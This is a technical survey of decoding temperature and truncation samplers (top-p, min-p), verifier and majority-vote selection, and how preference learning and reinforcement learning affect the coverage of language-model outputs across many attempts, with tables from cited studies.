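| 1.6 | 84.5 | 93.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 34.3 | 100 |

Top-p keeps only the right token until that token's probability falls below 90 percent. It then has to include wrong tokens to reach 90 percent, and at T = 2 it includes about 43,000 of them. Min-p compares each token's probability with the top token's, so the number of tokens in the tail doesn't affect which ones it keeps.

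Min-p becomes more permissive as the temperature *T* rises. It keeps a token if the token's score is within *T* × ln(1/threshold) of the top score. With a threshold of 0.1, that allows a gap of 2.3 at *T* = 1, 4.6 at *T* = 2 and 6.9 at *T* = 3.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, illustrate the difference with a sentence about what causes a rainbow, where the most probable next word is "light". At T = 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent and "sunlight" 1.3 percent. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4 percent without a cut-off and 38.2 percent with top-p. Min-p keeps only these two words, at 80.9 and 19.1 percent. Either word fits here, but if the second most probable token were a wrong digit in a calculation, its probability would have risen from 1 to 19 percent even with min-p.

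A cut-off can also remove the only token that leads to a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues give an example where the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. A top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three, while a min-p of 0.1 keeps only the first. If the second token begins the only correct answer, no number of attempts at T = 1 will solve the task with min-p. At T = 1.1, min-p keeps that token, with a probability of about 10 percent. The threshold and the temperature therefore need to be set together.

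### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produces better results than other cut-offs, especially at high temperatures. One of their tests used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent.

| *T* | No cut-off | Top-p of 0.9 | Min-p of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
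| 1.5 | 10.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy above T = 1, but top-p does equally well up to that point, and greedy decoding is about as good as anything. (The paper prints identical figures at the three highest temperatures for two different Llama models with a min-p of 0.1, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

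Much higher thresholds preserve more accuracy. With a min-p of 0.7, Mistral 7B scored about 40 percent at T = 3, close to its 39 percent under greedy decoding. But a threshold that high leaves few tokens to choose from, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it usually reduces variety.

The min-p paper was one of the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) later re-examined its evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that the evidence does not show that min-p is better than other samplers.

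Their main experiment controlled for tuning, because a sampler that gets more settings to try has more chances of a high score. They ran nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and a post-trained version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six thresholds each for top-k, top-p and min-p, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They then drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler and compared the best scores.

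In a blog post about this work, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format was wrong for most of the models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on two Gemma 2 models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found problems with a study where people rated stories for quality and diversity. The original paper left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of the data. Schaeffer's group compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p at three temperatures on both ratings, using the settings meant to give high diversity. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one of the twelve comparisons favoured min-p, the one for quality against plain sampling at T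 = 3.

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings, withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and running a second study with human raters. They explain that the software in the first study had applied the temperature after the cut-off instead of before it, which makes the samplers more alike. In the rainbow sentence, "light" has 98.3 percent of the probability before the temperature is applied, so both top-p and min-p would discard every other word, and applying a temperature afterwards could not bring those words back. Raters had also given 7 or 8 out of 10 to visibly garbled text, so Nguyen and colleagues added an instruction to penalize incoherence.

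Nguyen and colleagues say the second study supports their original findings. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret it differently, because min-p had an advantage only at temperatures where it scored lower than it did at a cooler setting. In April, Schaeffer (2026) wrote that the paper's central claims still had not changed.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at the same temperature, arguing that users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare samplers at their best settings. Min-p can perform better than other samplers at T = 2 without having a higher best score. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest min-p helps at high temperatures, where all the samplers do worse.

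The equal-tuning comparison is more relevant for someone who wants the most accurate single answer to a school mathematics problem, and it shows no general reason to prefer min-p. However, it measures one-attempt accuracy on fairly easy tasks, where low temperatures work best and cut-offs have little to remove. It does not test whether min-p increases coverage on hard tasks over hundreds of attempts, where a higher temperature can help. That would require comparing pass@k on those tasks with each sampler tuned equally.

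Newer cut-offs are designed to be fully independent of temperature. *Min-k Sampling* describes a rule that sorts the tokens by score and cuts off the tail at a sharp drop below the plausible tokens. The position of the drop does not depend on temperature, so the same tokens survive at every temperature. Even an extremely high temperature would then only make the probabilities of those tokens more equal.

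### Changing the temperature from token to token

Another way to prevent slips is to raise the temperature only at tokens where the model has a real choice. In the geometry example, using T = 2 for the choice of approach and greedy decoding for the other 500 tokens would give a 45 percent success rate, the same as min-p. However, it is hard to know in advance which tokens involve a real choice.

In *Hot or Cold?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed AdapT, a simple temperature rule for generating Python programs. They measured how badly a code model predicted each token in correct programs and found that the hardest tokens tended to come at the start of a line, especially the first line of an indented block. The model has to decide there what the program does next, while Python's grammar and the preceding code constrain the tokens that follow. AdapT therefore uses a higher temperature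 for the first token of each block and a lower one everywhere else.

The table compares AdapT's pass@15, in percent, with the best score from four fixed temperatures ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. MBPP is a set of 500 short Python tasks.

| Model | HumanEval, fixed | HumanEval, AdapT | MBPP, fixed | MBPP, AdapT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 43.9 | 43.9 | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| InCoder-6B | 32.9 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
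| CodeGeeX-13B | 36.0 | 40.9 | 35.6 | 36.0 |

AdapT's largest gain was about eight of the 164 HumanEval tasks, with CodeGeeX. The same model gained only 0.4 points on MBPP, and CodeGen gained nothing on HumanEval. AdapT also has two temperatures to tune instead of one, so the concern about unequal tuning applies here too. These models are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

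A rule based on Python's indentation can't be applied to a mathematical argument. A more general method could raise the temperature wherever the model's probabilities are spread over several tokens. But a model can be uncertain because several approaches are reasonable or because it can't reliably do a calculation that has only one right result. Extra randomness may help in the first case and will usually hurt in the second, and the probabilities may look the same in both. Wu and colleagues leave the effect of varying the temperature within one output to future work.

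### Trying a low temperature first

If a verifier can check each output, the user can vary the temperature between attempts. For a given number of attempts at each temperature, coverage is the same in any order, so the user can make the low-temperature attempts first without reducing it.

The earlier example had equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with the low temperature doing better on the easy ones and the high temperature on the hard ones. A user could make one attempt at the low temperature and, if it fails, up to 99 at the high one. The table shows the percentage of all tasks solved this way and with a single temperature throughout.

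| Method | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature only | 47.6 | 54.8 |
| High temperature only | 40.5 | 81.7 |
| One low, then 99 high | 47.6 | 81.5 |

The combined method has the best first-attempt accuracy and loses only 0.2 points of coverage. Stopping at the first success also cuts the average from 100 attempts per task to about 33, because an easy task needs slightly more than one attempt on average and a hard one about 64.

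This arrangement works because the verifier catches failures. It does not make any single attempt more reliable, so it is unsuitable for tasks where a failed attempt does damage, such as cancelling the wrong booking. If checking an output is slow, as when a person has to read a long proof, the time spent checking may also matter more than the compute spent sampling.

### Stopping when outputs agree

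Without a verifier, a user can treat agreement between outputs as a sign that a task is easy. Wu and colleagues used this idea to reduce the computation needed to sample at many temperatures. In each round, the model produces one new output per temperature for every unfinished task. The method stops sampling a task once the same answer makes up at least 80 percent of the outputs at every temperature, and uses the remaining attempts on tasks where the outputs still disagree.

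They also dropped the three lowest temperatures, 0.1 to 0.3, because the tasks solved at those temperatures were also solved at higher ones. The table gives the percentage reduction in computation compared with drawing 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures. The average also includes AIME 2024.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 (hardest) | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
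| Qwen3-8B | 31.6 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 78.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 49.5 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.2 | 36.3 | 29.9 | 78.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.0 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 32.4 | 26.9 |

Dropping three of twelve temperatures would by itself save 25 percent of the computation. For the smallest model on AIME, the total saving was also 25 percent, so stopping early contributed nothing. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, stopping early cut the remaining computation by about 39 percent. A stronger model's outputs agree sooner because more of the tasks are easy for it.

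The method solved as many tasks as the full version on every benchmark except Hi-ToM, a set of questions about characters' beliefs. There, it reduced Qwen3-1.7B's coverage from 55 to 42 percent and its compute by 78 percent. The drop in compute suggests that the model's samples often agreed on a wrong answer, so the method stopped before finding the right one.

Even with the largest average saving, the method requires a lot of computing. If computing is proportional to the number of samples, Qwen3-8B still uses more than six times as much as it does for the 1,024 samples at T = 0.6. For tasks that a model solves within about a thousand attempts, tuning one temperature probably takes less computing, since Orly and colleagues found that mixing adds little on those tasks.

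### Why voting loses rare correct answers

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the user draws many outputs and takes the most common final answer. This works well when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Suppose that 2 of 100 outputs are correct. The correct answer wins the vote outright only if no wrong answer appears more than once, and it loses if any wrong answer appears three times. In practice, wrong outputs often repeat a common mistake, so the correct answer almost always loses. Drawing 10,000 outputs would give about 200 correct ones, but a mistake that makes up 10 percent of outputs would appear about 1,000 times.

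A perfect verifier would find both correct outputs, and the task would count as solved. An imperfect verifier may do little better than voting. If *p* is the share of correct outputs, *a* the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, the chance that an accepted output is correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

When a model's outputs are correct 2 percent of the time (*p* = 0.02) and a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct outputs (*a* = 0.95), the value of the verifier depends on how often it accepts incorrect ones. If it accepts 5 percent of them, only 28 percent of the outputs it accepts are correct. That share rises to 66 percent if it accepts 1 percent of incorrect outputs, and to 95 percent if it accepts 0.1 percent. A verifier that seems accurate on ordinary tasks can therefore be nearly useless on the tasks where heavy sampling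 matters most, because correct outputs are rare there. To be useful, it must wrongly accept outputs much less often than the model produces correct ones.

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. The most common way to use these scores is best-of-n, which draws *n* outputs and returns the one with the highest score. A larger *n* produces more correct outputs but also more chances for a wrong one to get a very high score.

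### The best temperature depends on how the user selects

A temperature that works with a verifier can fail completely with voting, because voting selects the correct answer only if it is more common than each wrong one.

Suppose a model's first step has four options at T = 1. One has a 40 percent probability and leads to a wrong answer, while the other three have 20 percent each and lead to the correct answer. The correct answer gets 60 percent of the outputs and wins a vote over many outputs. At T = 0.5, it gets only 43 percent and loses, because lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most probable option. A user with a perfect verifier would hardly notice the difference, since ten attempts at T = 0.5 would still include a correct one 99.6 percent of the time.

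A higher temperature can therefore help voting by giving more weight to an answer that the model reaches in several ways, and by scattering the wrong answers. Past some point, though, slips also reduce the correct answer's share. Du, Yang and Welleck studied how to choose the temperature for methods that use many samples. Wu and colleagues cite their finding that the best temperature varies between datasets, and saw the best temperature for average accuracy vary across their own five benchmarks. A temperature tuned for voting on one kind of task may therefore work poorly on another, and one tuned for coverage may be wrong for voting on the same tasks.

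### How much coverage selection recovers

Yue and Qu (2026) measured this loss in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*. They used 441 hard geometry problems, and a specialized solver had failed on nearly all of them. They gave a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a description of each figure and asked for a derivation ending in a number. The model produced 16 outputs per problem at T = 0.8, and every selection method chose from the same outputs. The table gives the results in percent.

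| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One output, on average | 24.2 |
| Majority vote | 33.6 |
| Best-of-16 with a trained verifier | 36.5 |
| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 38.0 |
| At least one correct output (coverage) | 68.9 |

The best selection method solved 38 percent of the problems, although the sampled outputs included a correct answer for nearly 69 percent. Going from 8 to 16 outputs raised this coverage from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but raised accuracy with the weighted vote only from 37.9 to 38.0 percent. A larger generating model raised coverage by 2.8 points and the accuracy of the selected answers by 0.6, which could have been chance.

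The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each method picked the correct answer, grouped by how many of the 16 outputs contained it. Random choice means picking one output at random.

| Correct outputs | Random choice | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.3 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| Two | 12.5 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Three or more | 45.7 | 67.7 | 75.6 |

When only one output was correct, the weighted vote did slightly worse than random choice. Adding up scores favours answers that appear often, so a single correct output has to score higher than several copies of the same wrong answer combined. Best-of-16 ignores repetition and did about twice as well as random choice on those problems, but it still chose a wrong output 85 percent of the time. The weighted vote did better than best-of-16 when three or more outputs were correct.

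This pattern makes it harder to benefit from high temperatures without a strong verifier. The newly solved tasks mostly have very few correct outputs, and selection works worst on such tasks. A higher temperature can also reduce the number of correct outputs on easier tasks, where voting would have worked.

Better verifiers help somewhat. On a separate set of 184 hard problems, replacing the 7-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the weighted vote's accuracy from 53.4 to 57.6 percent, while coverage was 79.4 percent. Yue and Qu tried several other changes, including different ways of training the verifier and combining several verifiers, but none consistently closed the gap between accuracy and coverage.

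Matching the right number is an imperfect check. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to examine one derivation that reached the correct answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged that only 12 followed from the given facts. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but about an eighth of the rejections involved facts that were unclear in the written description, so GPT-5.4 may have been too strict. A user who needs a valid proof can still expect fewer usable outputs than the coverage figure suggests.

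### When wrong answers agree

Voting relies on wrong answers being scattered, and they are less scattered when a model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Each model's weights and sampling settings are the same in both cases, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.6.

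Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* outputs are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give answer *a*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong outputs agree is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six outputs are wrong and five of them give the same answer, *C* is 20/30, or 67 percent. If all six give different answers, *C* is zero.

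Reasoning raised the average of this measure in all ten comparisons (both models on five benchmarks). The average rose from 38 to 51 percent for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and from 10 to 19 percent for Qwen3-32B on AIME. With reasoning, a model also gets fewer and generally harder questions wrong, which could distort the comparison. But when Althoubi looked only at questions the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, the measure still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

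A plausible explanation is that without reasoning, the model makes more careless mistakes, which produce many different numbers. Reasoning would remove those mistakes and leave misunderstandings that lead to the same wrong answer each time. The experiment shows the clustering but does not test this explanation.

Although reasoning makes errors cluster, it also reduces the number of questions on which voting can fail, so voting does not get worse overall. The average share of questions with fewer than half the outputs correct fell from 37 percent without reasoning to 14 percent with it. On MATH-500, voting among eight outputs instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

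The damage would appear on questions where only a minority of the outputs are correct. In Althoubi's data, voting picked the right answer on 10 percent of such questions for reasoning models and 14 percent for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance. The average score is therefore weak evidence of whether voting can recover a reasoning model's rare correct answers.

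### Confidence as a guide to correctness

A user without a verifier might hope that the model's own probabilities reveal which outputs are correct. Wu and colleagues tested this using entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i P(i) \ln P(i)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The researchers calculated it at each step from the probabilities at T = 1, regardless of the sampling temperature, and averaged it over the output. A low average means the model was confident throughout.

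For an easy AIME question at T = 1, correct outputs from Qwen3-4B clearly had lower entropy than wrong ones. For a hard question that the model solved in 2 of 1,024 outputs, the correct outputs did not consistently have lower entropy. Two outputs are very little evidence, but the result makes sense. A rare solution may depend on one or two improbable steps among thousands of ordinary tokens, which would hardly change the average entropy, and a wrong solution can have equally low entropy on the other tokens.

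On easier questions, the correct outputs had higher entropy than the wrong ones at low temperatures and lower entropy at high temperatures. Wu and colleagues tried to use entropy to decide when to stop sampling, but it varied too much between datasets for one rule to work on all of them.

Althoubi found a similar reversal. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, a high probability on the final answer's tokens suggested that the answer was correct, but with reasoning it suggested that the answer was wrong, after adjusting for five other signals. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, the preceding text has usually determined the answer, so the probability mostly shows how strongly that text points to it.

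Weighting votes by confidence did not help either. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5 percent of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56 percent of the time.

These signals can still do well in the usual tests, which mix outputs from different tasks. Outputs on easy tasks are more often correct, so a signal can score well by telling easy tasks from hard ones, even if it is poor at choosing between outputs on the same task. In the geometry study, Yue and Qu's verifier scored a correct output above a wrong one about 82 percent of the time across all problems. But when only one of a problem's 16 outputs was correct, it ranked that output first 15 percent of the time.

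Running a check outside the model can provide information that the model's confidence does not. A program with a subtle error, for example, may look as convincing as a correct one until the two give different results on a test like Li and colleagues'.

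## How training changes what extra randomness can recover

Changing the temperature only rescales the probabilities a model already has, so the solutions that sampling can recover depend on the model's training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually spreads its outputs over many approaches. Post-training moves probability towards the answers that people or automatic checkers favour. This raises pass@1, but it can lower coverage over many attempts, because an approach that was uncommon may become almost impossible to sample.

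### How preference learning narrows outputs

In preference learning, people compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. The usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and a number *β* sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a share *q* of people prefer one output to another, and the reference model finds both equally likely. Slocum and colleagues prove that the ideal trained model produces the two outputs with odds of

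$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result applies to both reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method with the same ideal outcome. Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80 percent of people prefer one output and *β* is 0.1, the model produces that output 99.9999 percent of the time.

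In the geometry example, people preferred synthetic solutions by 60 to 40. With *β* = 0.1, the trained model uses coordinates only 1.7 percent of the time. Getting back to 40 percent would require a temperature of 10, which would turn the rest of the solution into nonsense. If training doesn't change the risk of an error at each of the 500 later tokens, the success rate peaks at about 2.8 percent, near T = 1.3, compared with a peak of 38 percent before training.

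A user with a verifier could still usually find a correct answer, since a hundred attempts would include one 94 percent of the time. With *β* = 0.05, however, the peak success rate per attempt drops to about 0.15 percent, and a hundred attempts would include a correct answer only 14 percent of the time.

### Training for variety

The penalty keeps the model close to the reference and also keeps its outputs varied. Slocum and colleagues separate these effects in Soft Preference Learning, a method that gives variety its own weight, *α*. The exponent in the formula becomes 1/*α*, so the model would use coordinates 12 percent of the time with *α* = 0.2 and 40 percent with *α* = 1.

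Mathematically, this is the same as applying a temperature of *α*/*β* to the DPO model's whole outputs instead of to one token at a time. The developer has to choose that temperature before training, so trying another value takes another training run.

The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with up to 128 attempts per task. On the hard GSM8K problems, it beat ordinary DPO by 10 percent and DPO at a raised sampling temperature by 4 percent. It needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128. It helped only on hard problems.

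The whole-output formula does not fully explain why the method produces less nonsense than a high sampling temperature. In the geometry example, where slips are independent, a whole-output temperature of 2 would cause as many slips as a token-by-token temperature of 2. A likely reason is that the training data consists of pairs of coherent answers, so training teaches the model to spread its probability over those answers and does little to make garbled text more likely.

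Too much variety also hurts. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with *α* well below 1, and they suggest that some disagreement between raters is noise, which a narrower model usefully filters out.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, extended the idea to agents that fix software bugs over many steps. They prove that when two solutions are equally good, the standard objective keeps their original odds, while adding a bonus for variety makes the rarer one more likely. A bonus that takes the square root of the odds, for example, turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. When agents could make several attempts and a selection system picked the best, theirs clearly outperformed agents trained with standard preference methods.

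### Do base models overtake trained ones?

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model produces a group of outputs for each task, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more probable. The most common version is GRPO.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more tasks than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable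 under the base models. They concluded that this training makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's outputs can add some.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base models' extra successes are guesses. They counted an output as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and used another model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

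They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose half the outputs use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and half use faulty reasoning, which gives it 30 percent of the time. The average score is then 60 percent, so outputs with sound reasoning tend to score above average, and training makes them more common. This works only when a group of outputs for the same task contains both right and wrong answers. If every output is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that task.

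To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but they show that some of the base models' rare correct answers come from sound reasoning.

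Programs that pass a full set of unit tests are much harder to guess, so guessing should distort programming results less. But the programming evidence is also mixed. Yue and colleagues found that the untrained models overtook the trained ones there too, while Wen and colleagues point to another team's trained model that kept its lead on LiveCodeBench.

Yue and colleagues used T = 0.6 for every model in their main comparison. A model with less varied outputs needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety, so using one temperature for all models may underestimate what the trained models can solve.

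### The tasks that training loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses fall mainly on tasks that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to find a solution. For a task with a 1 percent success rate, a group of eight outputs contains no correct one 92 percent of the time, so training rarely rewards the right approach. Meanwhile, training on easier tasks makes the model's outputs less varied in general, and the rare approach may disappear before training can reinforce it.

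To test this, Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on olympiad mathematics three times, with different random seeds. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent. On tasks with a success rate between about 0.2 and 10 percent before training, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points.

The overall drop is no larger than the usual difference between training runs, so the argument depends on the 39-point figure. The supporting counts are somewhat inconsistent, since Zhou reports about 201 lost tasks overall but 654 in the rarely solved group alone. The two counts may come from different sets of tasks, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The mechanism is plausible, but another team should confirm the size of the loss.

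Zhou also tried a simple remedy in which the base model attempts each task eight times before training on it. If all eight attempts fail, training applies no reward on that task and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With this change, pass@1 rose further, to 29.0 percent, and pass@256 reached 73.0 percent, above the base model's. Training seems able to raise accuracy without reducing coverage.

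Zhou expects that raising the temperature won't recover the right approach if training has made it extremely rare, though the paper doesn't test this. Arithmetic supports the idea. If a necessary first token has odds of one in a million at T = 1, raising the temperature to 2 improves them only to one in a thousand, and it makes errors far more common in the tokens that follow.

### The tasks that training makes solvable

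Training can also enable a model to solve tasks that the base model almost never solves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a task with five steps that must all be right. If each step succeeds 30 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.24 percent of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70 percent raises the whole task's success rate to 17 percent.

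The researchers tested this with invented forms of algebra, such as combining the positions of three rotors, so that models could not rely on remembered answers. The models trained only on single steps and then attempted problems with two to five steps. They counted a problem as solvable if a model's success rate was at least 12.5 percent. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts before training, 22.6 percent became solvable, with an average success rate of about 60 percent on these problems.

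Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but 128 failures in a row can easily happen when the true success rate is 1 or 2 percent. In the five-step example, the untrained model has a 91 percent chance of solving the task at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it did, Yue and colleagues would count the task as one the model could already solve. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts a model should get before a skill counts as missing.

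A higher temperature is a poor substitute for this kind of training, since it makes long chains of exact steps less reliable.

Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept their skills.

### Qwen3-4B against Polaris-4B

Wu and colleagues asked whether sampling at many temperatures could make up for less reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, the same model with further reinforcement learning, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They sampled Polaris at its developers' recommended temperature of 1.4 and Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4.

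Each model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once. Both failed on problems 14 and 15, while Qwen3-4B also failed on problem 28 and Polaris on problem 13. Wu and colleagues conclude that varying the temperature makes the original model comparable to the trained one. At any single temperature, the original model had only narrowed the gap.

That conclusion rests on one problem in each direction, and the comparison favours Qwen3-4B, which made 128 attempts at each temperature, for a total roughly 14 times that of Polaris. As in the earlier comparison with T = 0.6, the extra attempts alone could explain the result. A fair test would give Polaris the same number of attempts and range of temperatures.

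Also, Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason at length before Polaris's extra training. The result is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

### Changing only the first token

The wording of the training solutions can also cause narrowing. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained small models on puzzles that begin with a choice between two chains of equations. The example solutions always started down the right chain but never explained how to identify it. During training, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k at large *k* rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident in their first step even when it was wrong.

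The loss of coverage disappeared when the example solutions worked backwards from the target, so that no choice was needed, and also when each solution began with a short reason for its choice. With that reason included, the Qwen model reached 93 percent pass@1 and 100 percent pass@8.

Coverage also depended on how the training data mixed solution methods. Half of the solutions to a set of school mathematics problems were in ordinary language and half were in code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the models learned to commit to one method per problem and coverage fell, but it stayed nearly stable when each problem came with both.

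If training mainly makes the first few tokens less varied, varying them might recover the lost solutions. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues tested this by picking the first token at random from the eight most probable, then letting the model continue normally. This is like using an extremely high temperature with a top-k of 8 for the first token only. The table compares this method with raising the temperature throughout the output, and shows percentages on GSM8K for models early and late in training.

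| Model and training stage | pass@1, first token varied | pass@1, T = 1.3 | pass@1, T = 1.6 | pass@64, first token varied | pass@64, T = 1.3 | pass@64, T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, early | 36 | 25 | 4 | 92 | 88 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, late | 42 | 41 | 35 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| EvoLM-1B, early | 8 | 5 | 2 | 72 | 66 | 33 |
| EvoLM-1B, late | 17 | 15 | 12 | 79 | 80 | 76 |

Varying the first token reduced first-attempt accuracy less in every row. But by the late stage, when ordinary sampling had lost the most coverage, T = 1.3 did almost as well. So for these two very small models, even an ordinary increase in temperature could still recover most of the missing solutions. Zhou's worry about approaches that have almost disappeared may apply only to more extreme narrowing.

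The first token can also affect accuracy directly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) noticed that their reinforcement-trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When they forced the base model to begin the same way on 120 AIME problems, its pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent and its pass@16 from 30 to 35 percent. This recovered about a third of the pass@1 gain from reinforcement learning.

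### Sharper sampling without training

Base models can benefit from less randomness as well as more. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du made the outputs of base models less random and came close to the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole output to a power, usually 4, which is equivalent to a whole-output temperature of 0.25.

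Lowering the temperature token by token gives a different result from power sampling. Both methods raise a token's own probability to a power, but power sampling also weights the token by what *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes as a future-quality factor. This factor is larger when a few continuations hold most of the probability after that token.

In the earlier example, opening A led to one completion and opening B to three equally likely ones. At a power of 2, the second factor is 1 for A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for B. This difference is large enough that power sampling chooses A more often, even though low-temperature sampling chooses B more often.

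Adding up every possible continuation is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites the text from a random earlier point. The new version replaces the old one with a probability that depends mainly on how likely each version is under the model. With ten rewrites per block, the model generates about nine times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

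| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which partly explains its weaker result on HumanEval, a programming test. A low temperature alone provided most of the gain over the base model in all four rows. Power sampling kept more coverage than reinforcement learning did. On MATH-500, power sampling's pass@k was higher than the trained model's for every *k* above 1, and it matched the base model's at large *k*.

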